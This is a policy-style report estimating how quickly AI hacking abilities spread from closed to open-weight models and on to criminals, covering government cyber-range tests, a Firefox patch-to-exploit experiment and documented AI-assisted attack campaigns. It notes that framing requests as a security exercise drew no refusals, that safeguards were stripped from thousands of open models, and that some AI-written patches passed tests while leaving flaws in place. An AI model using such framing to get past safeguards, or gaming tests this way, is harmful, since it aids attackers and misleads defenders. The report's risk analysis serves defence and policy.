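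Public tests tend to make open-weight models look better than they are, because developers can train on very similar problems. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on its own private software-engineering test. The forum post *how far behind are open models* compares public and private tests more broadly and concludes that public tests underestimate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also notes that people running private tests may use outside companies to host the open-weight models, and a badly run service could make those models look worse than they are.

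A short lag in general ability doesn't guarantee a short lag in hacking. On Raschka's general index, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. If Moonshot published them on 27 July as planned, the 95 days go back to 23 April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. But Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with GPT-5.5's 41%. So Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag, and the four-month average that Epoch AI found for general ability in the first part of 2026, probably understate the lag for hacking somewhat.

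The lag may also be shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues argue that it moves in cycles, in which a leading laboratory pulls ahead by finding a new way to improve its models, and others then work out what it did and catch up. By their measure, open-weight models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview of September 2024. They took 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5 and six to match GPT-5.2, the models that began the current cycle in late 2025. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the lag halves with each cycle. That is a strong conclusion to draw from three cycles, particularly as they chose different tests for each one.

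The cycles are a good reason to be cautious about AISI's figure of four to seven months. Its testers found that GLM-5.2 had caught up with closed models from November 2025 and February 2026, which predate that spring's large advance. AISI warns that the result can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the advance.

### What fits on a home computer?

Anyone who rents a server needs an account with the company that owns it, but someone with a home computer can run a model without anyone else knowing. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that one top gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best closed ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a small model that Alibaba released in July 2025 scored 53 on a general index, one point more than OpenAI's o1 had scored the previous December.

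The models in that comparison were small, mostly with 4 billion to 33 billion parameters. GLM-5.3 reportedly has about 744 billion. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, its weights take up nearly 1,500 gigabytes, while the gaming card has 32 gigabytes of memory. Rounding each parameter to fewer bits makes a model smaller but less precise. Eight bits per parameter would bring GLM-5.3 down to 744 gigabytes, and four bits to 372. Fitting it on one card would require an average of about a third of a bit per parameter, which would leave almost nothing of the original model.

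CAISI tested an eight-bit version of GLM-5.2, which seems to be the one Z.ai provides to customers, and matched the developer's published scores on a set of graduate-level science questions and a mathematics competition. Compressing the model to half its size therefore seems to do little harm on tests like these. The results don't show what happens at four bits or fewer, or during a long break-in, where one early mistake can spoil every later step.

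Compression might reduce performance more on long tasks than on short ones, because small losses at each step compound. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of completing each of 32 steps and can't recover from a failure. It will finish the task about 72% of the time. If compression lowers the chance to 97% per step, it will finish only about 38% of the time, although a test of single steps would show a drop of just two percentage points. Real models can often recover from mistakes, so the true effect is probably smaller.

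The home-computer estimate may also understate the lag for hacking, because it comes from general tests made up mostly of separate questions. On AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on narrow tasks but nearly seven months behind on the long break-in. Epoch also warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. If public tests also understate this lag by a factor of two, it is one to two years rather than 6 to 12 months.

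That is a guess based on an estimate more than a year old, but it suggests that a home computer in December 2026 could run something like the best closed models of late 2024 to late 2025. Opus 4.5, one of the best of those models, typically got about a third of the way through the simulated break-in.

### Where the closed models are now

The next capabilities to spread will be those that closed models have gained since April 2026. AISI describes the improvements in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 that month as some of the largest it has seen. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, called the models' cyber performance extraordinary but argued that it still fit the existing trend. Both could be right, because a steep trend can produce large jumps between successive models.

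Later tests showed further improvement without a new release. AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, where Mythos Preview had scored 57%, and was the first to reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber ability. OpenAI says a model reaches this threshold if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only the goal.

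The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware, where the model has more room to improve. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate of 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult category.

By then AISI needed a harder test and had built Zero Energy with the help of the security company SpecterOps. The test simulates a research company's network, with stronger protections than The Last Ones and no planted route in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both models had broken in without human help on every completed attempt.

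The attacks were also cheap. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's attacks typically took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra's typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the newer model succeeded in all 12 attempts, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

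Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the speed of progress caught AISI off guard. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped review the network's security design, responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), warning that such models change the risks for every organisation.

The test was still easier for the models than a real attack in several ways. OpenAI's safeguards were off, so an ordinary customer could not expect the same help. The network ran automatic protection software, but no person or AI was there to respond to an alarm. AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work properly in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. The designers intended the models to break into the outer systems before reaching the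 protected ones, but a configuration error let them skip that step for some systems. The network was also small and used no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today.

Some of these differences could make real networks easier to attack than the simulated one. Zorz notes that the simulation had none of the old, neglected equipment that real organisations accumulate and that often gives attackers an easier way in. AISI also thinks the model could do better with a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding it.

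Open-weight models have only partly caught up with the closed models of April. The next capabilities they are due to gain are those GPT-6 Astra showed in September and December, when it built working exploits for every flaw in ExploitBench and broke into a protected network by a route nobody had planted. If the lag of four to seven months holds, an open-weight model will match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027, and its users will be able to run it without OpenAI's safeguards.

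## What have attackers with few resources done with AI so far?

By AISI's measure, open-weight models catch up with closed ones at hacking in four to seven months, but an attacker still has to use that ability to break into a system. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks on the Firefox web browser. By then, government agencies and security companies were reporting real attacks in which AI did much of the work. Most of the attackers they identified belonged to organised groups, some linked to states, so there is much less evidence about lone amateurs.

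### A browser exploit for $1,000

The experiment concerned the patch gap, the delay that WannaCry exploited between a fix becoming public and users installing it. With Firefox, the gap opens early because Mozilla, its maker, publishes fixes in the browser's public source code before shipping them to users. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), a German account of the experiment, explains that Mozilla presents these fixes as ordinary improvements and gives no details of the flaws. Someone with enough skill can still work out the flaw from the fix.

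*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on all six versions of Firefox that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information that was public when each version came out. A user who merely opened the attacker's web page could have lost files, saved passwords and the cookies that keep people logged in to websites. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12. According to KIberblick, it worked without further help after one initial instruction.

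The $1,000 leaves out most of the spending. Epoch's researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox altogether, including preliminary tests and building a realistic environment cut off from the internet. That is about $17,000 for each of the six versions. A real attacker might not need the offline environment, but would probably have to pay for some failures. If the first attacker shared the finished set-up, others could skip the cost of preparation and start at $1,000.

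Similar attacks on Google Chrome failed, although the researchers spent around $100,000 on computing for those too. Ament and colleagues caution that better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. They mention Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out a few days after they published.

Six successes out of six is also slightly less impressive than it sounds, because the attacks on the most recent versions were not independent. Each combined a flaw that a fix had revealed with the same unpublished second flaw. Mozilla fixed the second flaw in Firefox 159 on 27 October, which should make further attacks of this kind harder.

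The researchers met no refusals from GLM-5.3 and set off no safeguards, even when they used Z.ai's own service. They described the task as a security exercise, which any attacker could also do. Yet Z.ai had planned to use the two-week delay before releasing the model's weights to strengthen its safety controls, Axios reported.

The experiment was designed to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but no amateur took part. AI researchers ran it, and they had spent a great deal of money learning how to get results from the model. The experiment shows that a freely available model can supply the scarcest skill in this kind of attack. It doesn't show that a beginner could have got the model to produce the exploit, or could have used it afterwards.

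Lambert (2026) points out in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that finding an exploit is only one of several steps, and that the attacker also has to get people to visit the web page. The criminals who used the Coruna and DarkSword kits had already solved this with advertisements and thousands of hacked websites. A $1,000 exploit is therefore worth much more to such a gang than to a teenager who can't attract visitors.

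### The attacks since September

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in a blog post of 24 November 2026, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, that AI-assisted attacks had risen since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers were using programs written for authorised security testing, together with either cheap open models or access to closed models bought from illegal resellers.

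These programs are agents. The operator sets a goal, and the agent divides it into steps, runs ordinary hacking tools, reads the results and chooses what to do next. It can work on many targets at once. In the campaigns investigators have described so far, people still chose the targets and oversaw the work, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026).

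None of the weaknesses that the attackers exploited were new, and the NCSC thought good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The programs worked quickly, searched exhaustively, learned from failures at once and cost little to run. But they were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that later programs might be stealthier. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold inside a network.

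American agencies gave similar warnings. In November the FBI reported that attackers had been misusing one free testing program since at least August, about a month after its release. On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) extended the warning to all such programs. The FBI said attackers had been targeting governments, law enforcement and other critical sectors around the world since at least October. "Super intelligence" here means AI. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) explains that a presidential order requires the term.

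Neither country's agencies have published a count. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, said it had responded to "numerous" incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators, but it didn't separate failed attempts from break-ins.

According to The Hacker News, a search for control panels of the program the FBI had warned about found 8,427 exposed on the internet between June and late November. About 90% first appeared after 8 October, when the site that hosted the program removed it following reports of abuse. But researchers and professional testers run these panels too, and nobody knows how many belonged to attackers.

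NCSC officials said at the launch of the agency's annual review on 3 November that software makers were finding far more flaws than before, but that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Three weeks later the agency announced its "marked rise". Both statements can be right if attackers were using AI mainly against old weaknesses and leaving most of the newly discovered flaws alone. In that case, they hadn't yet needed the strongest models' ability to find unknown flaws, which is the ability that worries people most.

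### Who were the attackers?

The FBI did not identify anyone in its December announcement, and Skinner notes that it announced no arrests. But according to Martin, the FBI had warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using the free testing program. Attackers reportedly used the program to break into the European Commission in October.

Companies have been more specific. Microsoft and the security company CrowdStrike each named a Chinese group that had used the program. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, before most of the autumn attacks. Otto's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) summarises the main cases.

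| Attackers | Identified by | What they did with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Storm-0940, aligned with the Chinese state | Microsoft | Tried to sign in to the cloud systems of more than 2,250 organisations; sometimes had privileged access in under three hours |
| Vapor Panda, based in China | CrowdStrike | Targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries; planted malware at nine |
| A spy operation aligned with Russia | Anthropic | Hit more than 20 government and defence organisations in Ukraine and the rest of Europe |
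| Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group | Anthropic | Took over 2,100 access tokens for the cloud systems of more than 40 companies in about 34 hours |
| Two undergraduates at a Chinese university | Anthropic | Found more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in a month |
| A lone political activist | Anthropic | Targeted European political parties |

The first three groups were not short of resources, and ShinyHunters' affiliates had an established criminal network behind them. Only the last two rows are about individuals. Their results are the least certain, because the students found possible flaws, and Otto says whom the activist targeted but not what the attack achieved.

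The activist used stolen access keys, so somebody else paid for the computing. Illegal resellers offer similar access to closed models. The advertised price of running a model is the most that attackers like these would have to pay, and theft can matter more than any fall in the price of compute.

The cases suggest that AI helped the activist, the criminals and the spies work faster and with fewer people. Anthropic argues that each ran campaigns that a year earlier would have required many skilled people. The cases don't support Otto's stronger claim that AI has removed the skill advantage states once had over lone criminals. The Russian-aligned operator had its own Windows malware, a kit for breaking into phones and a phishing platform, and used AI to rebuild the malware whenever security products recognised it. Nothing in the activist's case suggests a comparable operation.

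It is also hard to generalise from Anthropic's cases, because the company says that it chose the most notable ones and that they aren't typical of misuse, and it can see only what people do with its own models. However, none of the hacking cases involved its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. The attackers got these results with models that Anthropic considered less dangerous.

In a broader sample, most attackers seem to have wanted a programming assistant. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary, covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About 67% of the accounts were used to write malware, but only 6.5% (about 54) were used to move around inside a network after a break-in. The figures can't show whether this pattern changed in the autumn, when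 free programs that could carry out a whole attack became common.

Britain's NCSC dealt with more than 200 incidents affecting the country's critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026 and believed about 75% had links to states, according to *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the defence think tank RUSI. These figures cover attacks of every kind, not only those involving AI. Governments have particular reason to attack infrastructure, so their share of all attacks is probably much smaller.

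Individuals may simply be harder to detect than groups. Investigators follow groups for years and learn to recognise their habits, whereas a person who runs a free program a few times with a stolen key may leave nothing that connects one attack with the next. The small number of known cases is therefore weak evidence either way about whether amateurs are doing this.

### How much does AI help a beginner?

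A controlled study could directly measure how much AI helps beginners. Researchers would randomly give some beginners an AI model and others only ordinary tools and a search engine, set both groups the same tasks, and compare how many in each succeeded. Without the second group, they couldn't tell how much of a success came from the model rather than the person.

The real cases have no such comparison. Anthropic calls the additional harm an attacker can do with AI "uplift" and judges it by the speed, scale and depth of an operation, but it has to estimate what the attacker would have done without AI. It also hears mainly about people who got far enough to attract attention, so beginners who asked a model for help and gave up are likely to be missing. Without a count of the failures, a collection of successful cases can't show whether half of beginners succeed with AI or one in a thousand.

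The Firefox experiment has a different gap because the researchers had built and tested everything around the model beforehand. It is good evidence of what the model could do with very little instruction, but a beginner would have to find, install and repair those other parts alone. Some hobbyists couldn't get the free screen-reading program to start.

The NCSC's judgement that the new programs give attackers no new capability may not hold for beginners. It referred to tools that the typical attacker could already get. The programs mostly save time for criminals who know how to use those tools, but they also let someone who has never known which tool to run, or what its results mean, start using them. The published incidents don't show how often this has happened.

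### Would public weights have been a disaster?

A few weeks before Epoch published its experiment, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Claude Mythos in April. He pointed to GLM-5.3, which he considered about as capable. Its weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little sign that much had changed. Lambert expected a leak to cause more security incidents, but thought it would speed up existing trends without creating a new kind of danger.

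He was answering people who had expected much worse. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got Mythos. Anthropic wrote that the consequences could be severe if such capabilities spread to people who would misuse them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicted chaos, because attackers would have unknown exploits for nearly all software.

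People then began calling October "Black October" because of the many reports of critical flaws in widely used software. On 30 October, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his claim but was nervous about it, and that he wasn't a security expert. He expected the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it maintains its software, and he was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for that. He thought the chaos had so far been confined to people who run large digital products.

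The rise in reported flaws doesn't settle the argument by itself, because much of it could come from defenders using AI to find flaws before anyone exploits them. Lambert took the news that emergency security teams were overstretched as a sign that the system was working.

The timing weakens his comparison between GLM-5.3 and Mythos, though. GLM-5.3's weights came out at the end of August, more than four months after Anthropic's Project Glasswing began giving selected defenders early access to the company's strongest model so that they could find and fix flaws. A leak in April would have given attackers that same model before most of this work had begun. A fairly quiet September is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened in April.

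The two models may not be equally good, either. Barry's lag of six to seven months would put GLM-5.3, released in August, level with the best closed models of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos. GLM-5.3 also did worse than Fable 5, Mythos's public counterpart, at building exploits. And a month is a short time to judge by. Criminals were using EternalBlue within 16 days, but other capabilities took years to reach them.

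The timing of the NCSC's "marked rise" doesn't clearly count against Lambert, because the public evidence isn't enough to separate the effect of GLM-5.3's weights from the effect of the free testing program. The rise began in September, just after the release of the weights, but attackers were already misusing the program in August, and some were using closed models through illegal resellers.

Events haven't confirmed the gloomier predictions either. The British and American warnings describe stolen data, footholds in networks and some downtime, which is serious but far from what most people would call a disaster. Lambert calls the predictions falsifiable, but none of the three he quotes gives a date or an amount of damage. Each side could reasonably cite the events of autumn 2026 as evidence that it was right.

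### Do the same models help defenders?

More broadly, Lambert thinks that open models help keep attack and defence in balance. The strongest closed models have helped defenders find flaws. In November, OpenAI said that its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 unknown flaws in Firefox and suggested fixes to Mozilla, which began sending out updates (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026). The British government extended a planned four-week trial of frontier models on its own networks. Martin reports that the trial found hundreds of potential problems, some critical.

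But the ability is the same whoever uses it. OpenAI also said that GPT-6 Cyber had built 948 working exploits for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers.

Repairing a flaw can be harder for a model than finding it. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write fixes for six serious and complicated flaws. A fix succeeded only if it blocked every known way of exploiting the flaw and didn't wrongly change how the program behaved. Few met this standard. The models often blocked only some of the exploits, or added code that passed the tests but left the cause in place.

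Mierczuk and colleagues at the password-manager company 1Password conclude that highly automated repair is currently more likely to cause or hide problems than to solve them. They tested only six difficult flaws, and newer models may do better. Still, an attacker needs only one working exploit and can discard the failures, while a defender who installs a bad fix may not find out until someone breaks in.

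The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) argues that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. An attacker loses little when an agent crashes a stranger's computer, but a company whose own agent shuts down the payroll system has caused the kind of damage it was trying to prevent. Martin reports that David Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term, because nobody can yet rely on autonomous defence.

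The agency's annual review is more optimistic. It says the lasting advantage will stay with defenders, who control their own systems and can monitor and change them, if they invest in doing so. The two judgements are about different periods, so they don't necessarily conflict. The review's conclusion is not very reassuring for small organisations, which also control their systems but may have nobody to monitor them.

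Attackers' speed is already a problem for organisations that depend on people to respond. Storm-0940 sometimes went from first targeting an organisation to gaining privileged access in less than three hours. The FBI advises organisations to have their systems cut off stolen accounts and infected machines automatically, and to let staff review the decision afterwards.

Finding flaws faster also creates more patch gaps. Each public fix can help attackers find the flaw it repairs and exploit it until users have installed the fix, and the Linux kernel project alone fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. If a fix becomes public a week before its release and a model needs two days to build an exploit, the attacker has five days in which ordinary users can't install the fix. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they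 are ready to ship. They note that keeping source code secret won't protect other software for long, since Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work backwards from Windows updates in a similar way.

Faster updates also don't protect equipment that no longer receives them. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, complained in November that organisations keep such equipment running to save money. Attackers can study the fixes for newer versions and look for the same flaws in the old ones, where nobody will repair them.

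## How quickly should new AI offensive capabilities be expected to spread?

Criminals were using the NSA's EternalBlue exploit within 16 days of its publication. In the 41 years since van Eck read computer screens from a van in London, no criminal has been publicly confirmed to have done the same. An estimate for AI capabilities has to start with why the first technique spread so much faster than the second.

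### The historical lags

The table gives the four dates for each of the best-documented capabilities. Brackets show the time since the previous known date in the row, unless otherwise noted.

| Capability | First use | Public demonstration | Packaged tool | Non-state use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading screens from radio signals | 1943 | 1985 (42 years) | 2013 (nearly 29 years) | No confirmed case |
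| Reading keys from their sound | 1956 | 2004 (48 years) | None in wide use | No confirmed case |
| Finding a DES key | Unknown | 1997 | 2012 (15 years) | No dated case |
| Listening to encrypted 2G calls | Unknown | 2010 | None easy to use | No dated case |
| Imitating a phone mast | 1996 | 2010 (14 years) | By March 2014 (under 4 years) | By March 2014 (no known gap) |
| EternalBlue | About 2012 | April 2017 (about 5 years) | The published code itself | April 2017 (within 16 days) |
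| Coruna | February 2025 | None before criminals had it | A working kit from the start | End of 2025 (about 10 months after first use) |
| DarkSword | November 2025 | March 2026, when it leaked (about 4 months) | A working kit from the start | 2026 (within a year of first use) |

The starting dates for screens and keys are for cipher machines, not computers. An average of these lags would mean little because half of the rows have no final date, and some may never have one.

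### Why some lags lasted decades

EternalBlue is the best evidence that secrecy slows the spread of offensive capabilities. The exploit was just as easy to copy in 2012 as in 2017, but the NSA kept it to itself for about five years, and criminals were using it about two weeks after it leaked. Secrecy seems to explain nearly all of that difference. It also slowed the spread of TEMPEST eavesdropping and of methods for breaking the A5/1 phone cipher.

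Capabilities that need physical equipment spread more slowly, even after publication, because somebody has to build each copy. A software kit like DarkSword can be downloaded in minutes. At the rate the price fell between the two DES machines, a tenfold reduction in the price of equipment takes more than seven years.

Having to be near the target is the hardest obstacle to remove, because cheaper chips don't lower the cost of getting there. But it matters much less when one trip reaches thousands of victims, as it did with the fake phone masts.

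AI hacking has few of these obstacles. The model is a file, it works over a network, and one operator can attack many targets in parallel. The remaining obstacles are secrecy, since the leading laboratories don't share their weights and methods, and the large computers needed to run the best open-weight models. This secrecy is weaker than the NSA's was, because someone had to steal EternalBlue before others could use it, whereas attackers can get a similar ability from another company's open-weight model without stealing anything.

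### Adding up the stages

This section combines the measured lags for AI with the software cases to estimate how long a new hacking ability takes to reach criminals. The estimate covers the time from when a leading laboratory announces or sells a model with that ability to when people outside government first misuse it in a case that investigators later document. The ranges, best guesses and totals are new estimates, not figures that the researchers published.

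| Stage | Range | Best guess | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model to an equally good open-weight model | 3–9 months | 5 months | 4–7 months in AISI's tests; 3–4 for Kimi K3's first full break-in; 8.5 for the first reasoning model |
| Open-weight model to a packaged tool | 0–6 months | 1 month | Free hacking agents that can run on open models already exist |
| Packaged tool to non-state use | 0.5–10 months | 2 months | 16 days for EternalBlue; about a month for the free testing program; 10 months for Coruna |

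The first range is the best supported. *Beyond the binary*, a Centre for Future Generations policy report on open-weight models, likewise describes these models as catching up "in only a few months". The first range is wider than AISI's because Cloutier and colleagues found a longer lag after the first reasoning model than after later advances.

The second estimate, zero to six months, is mostly judgement. When a better model comes out, the owner of a hacking agent may only need to connect it, so the wait could be zero. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who works on AI safeguards, says in a talk that people have deliberately removed the safeguards from 7,000 open-weight models (Casper, in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*). The range extends to six months because a new kind of attack might need a new kind of tool.

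The best guesses add up to eight months, the shortest times to three and a half, and the longest to 25. But the stages are unlikely to be all short or all long. The total averages about 12 months, with a roughly 80% chance of falling between 9 and 16, if each stage's best guess is its most likely length, the probability falls steadily towards either end of its range, and the stages vary independently. The average is higher than eight months because each stage could exceed its best guess by more than it could fall short of it.

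The range of 9 to 16 months assumes that the lengths of the stages are independent, which is questionable. A very profitable capability might attract toolmakers and criminals at once, shortening both of the later stages, so the true range is probably wider.

Running the model at home probably becomes possible 6 to 24 months after the closed model's release. Most criminals don't need to wait for that, because they can rent a server. Running it at home matters more to someone who is afraid of leaving a record of an account or a payment.

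Some attackers don't need to wait for open weights because they can use stolen or resold access to a closed model. If the developer's filters don't catch a capability, misuse could begin within weeks of the model's release.

The public learns of misuse later still. The FBI reported in November on misuse that had begun by August, and the NCSC reported a "marked rise" about two months after it began. Anyone relying on official warnings should therefore expect to learn of misuse two or three months after it starts.

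### Checking the estimate against 2026

The largest recent jump came in April 2026, when Anthropic said its Mythos models had unprecedented abilities to find software flaws, according to The Straits Times' *AI cybersecurity risks* (2026). Kimi K3 matched Mythos Preview's first complete break-in within four months. Attackers were misusing the free testing program by August, and British officials saw attacks rise from September.

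The attacks came four or five months after the jump, which is about half the low end of the estimate. Taken at face value, the estimate is much too long.

However, the attackers don't seem to have been using the capabilities that were new in April. Mythos stood out for finding unknown flaws and building exploits for them, while the NCSC found that the autumn's attackers were exploiting old weaknesses. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June, matched closed models from November 2025 and February 2026. The attacks of August and September came 6 to 10 months after those models. This still suggests that the estimate is too slow, but by a few months at most.

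Counting from the first known state use gives a similar answer. Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 espionage campaign in September 2025, and 11 months later criminals and state-sponsored groups were misusing the free program.

None of this evidence tests the estimate independently, because the one-month figure for the testing program and the lag for Kimi K3 come from the same summer and were both used to make the estimate. Later attacks will provide a better test. If the estimate is right, investigators will first find non-state attackers using April's abilities between January and August 2027, for instance by turning new browser fixes into exploits as Epoch's researchers did. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so its ability to break into a protected network unaided should reach such attackers between June 2027 and January 2028.

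These dates are for the first documented group, which will probably be an organised gang. They don't predict when a beginner could do the same, because nobody has measured how much AI helps beginners.

### Eavesdropping is different

AI that reads screens or keystrokes already runs on a laptop or a gaming graphics card, so the same arithmetic would be misleading for it. Packaging these models has also become quick. Tuch and Ostertág's one-click version came 14 months after *Deep-TEMPEST*. A reasonable guess is that a published result takes one to three years to become a tool that a patient hobbyist can run.

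There is no sound basis for predicting when the last stage, criminal use, will begin. A better model helps a thief little if he still has to record each victim from outside their window.

Eavesdropping on typing through a video call is the exception, because the attacker doesn't have to be nearby. If the error rate on unfamiliar keyboards falls far enough, this kind of eavesdropping would start to spread the way software does.

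### Were the cases chosen because they spread?

The table is to some extent skewed toward tools that leaked. The public knows about EternalBlue because somebody stole and published it. The NSA may have other exploits just as old that never got out, and an accurate average would include them. The table therefore makes government hacking tools seem more likely to leak than they are. It also omits criminals who were never caught, which biases it in the opposite direction.

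This bias distorts the AI estimate less than the historical lags. Chinese companies have been publishing strong weights as a matter of business, so the first stage doesn't depend on an accident. But if they stopped, 3–9 months would be the wrong range for the next model, and the table doesn't show what the right range would be.

The older capabilities began with states, while the leading AI capabilities began with companies. This difference mostly shortens the lag, because a company has to sell access to its model to earn money from it, whereas a spy agency benefits from keeping its capabilities secret. Some states may even be among the followers. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) reports concern that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea could rapidly catch up with AI developed in the United States. The decades in the table's second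 column are therefore a poor guide to AI, and the estimate doesn't use them.

### Does skill still hold people back?

In a classic paper, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that tacit knowledge, the skill that people carry in themselves and can't fully write down, is crucial to making a nuclear bomb. They drew on the history of the bomb and its designers' recollections. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, they argued, nuclear weapons would in an important sense be uninvented. Anyone who wanted them again would have to do something close to inventing them, even with the old documents.

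The usual counterexample is the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts how the Livermore laboratory in California asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified information. They succeeded, but they only had to produce a design, the part of the work that can be written down. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists what else a country would need, including fissile material, processing plants, several kinds of specialist and an institution able to manage a huge construction project.

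Hacking needs much less of this because its products are files. AI also complicates the distinction between tacit and explicit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of explicit knowledge as something that people can store, copy and transfer by impersonal means, such as computer files. A model's weights fit that definition, but nobody has written down how the model finds a flaw, just as an expert couldn't write down how they find one. People can therefore download a skill that once passed only from person to person, even if nobody understands how it works.

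Downloading a model doesn't give an attacker all the skill needed to use it. Epoch's researchers had to spend heavily on preparation and preliminary tests for their Firefox experiment. An attacker must also choose victims, avoid detection and turn stolen data into money. The need for tacit skill is probably the best reason to expect the later stages of spread to take months instead of days, but it is a weak reason to expect them to take decades.

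### Does organisation matter?

Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* that to adopt a military innovation, a group needs both money and the organisational capacity to change how it recruits, trains and operates. How much of each an innovation requires helps determine how fast and how far it spreads. Rich countries will adopt an expensive weapon that fits existing habits, while a cheap one that requires a new kind of organisation will go to whoever can reorganise.

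Horowitz applied the theory to terrorist groups as well as states, using suicide bombing as a case. He measured a group's flexibility by its age, on the view that older organisations resist change. In an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, two critics object that this doesn't match the management research the theory builds on, and that a group's size would be a better measure. The choice of measure affects predictions about AI, since new gangs should adopt AI agents first if age matters, but the first adopters might be small gangs of any age if size does. Anthropic and others have published too few cases to show which prediction is right.

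On either measure, AI agents require little from a criminal organisation. They provide access or data, which gangs already buy from one another, and they may replace some staff. But a gang still needs the rest of its operation, such as the websites the Coruna gang used to reach its victims.

According to a *Book Review* in the Yale Review of International Studies, Horowitz notes that innovations often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few potential adopters are left. The estimate of 9 to 16 months is for the first adopters, at the bottom of that curve. The steep part, when most victims would notice, could come a year or more later.

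### If few people want to attack

Most people with a dangerous ability never use it. But *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that very few people have both the skills and the desire to carry out a biological attack, and that AI might give the skills to those who already have the desire.

Suppose that in a population of ten million, 1,000 people are able to carry out some attack and 100 want to. If ability and desire are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.01, so there is about a 1% chance that such a person exists. If AI makes a million people able to carry out the attack, the expected number rises to ten, even though the number who want to is still 100.

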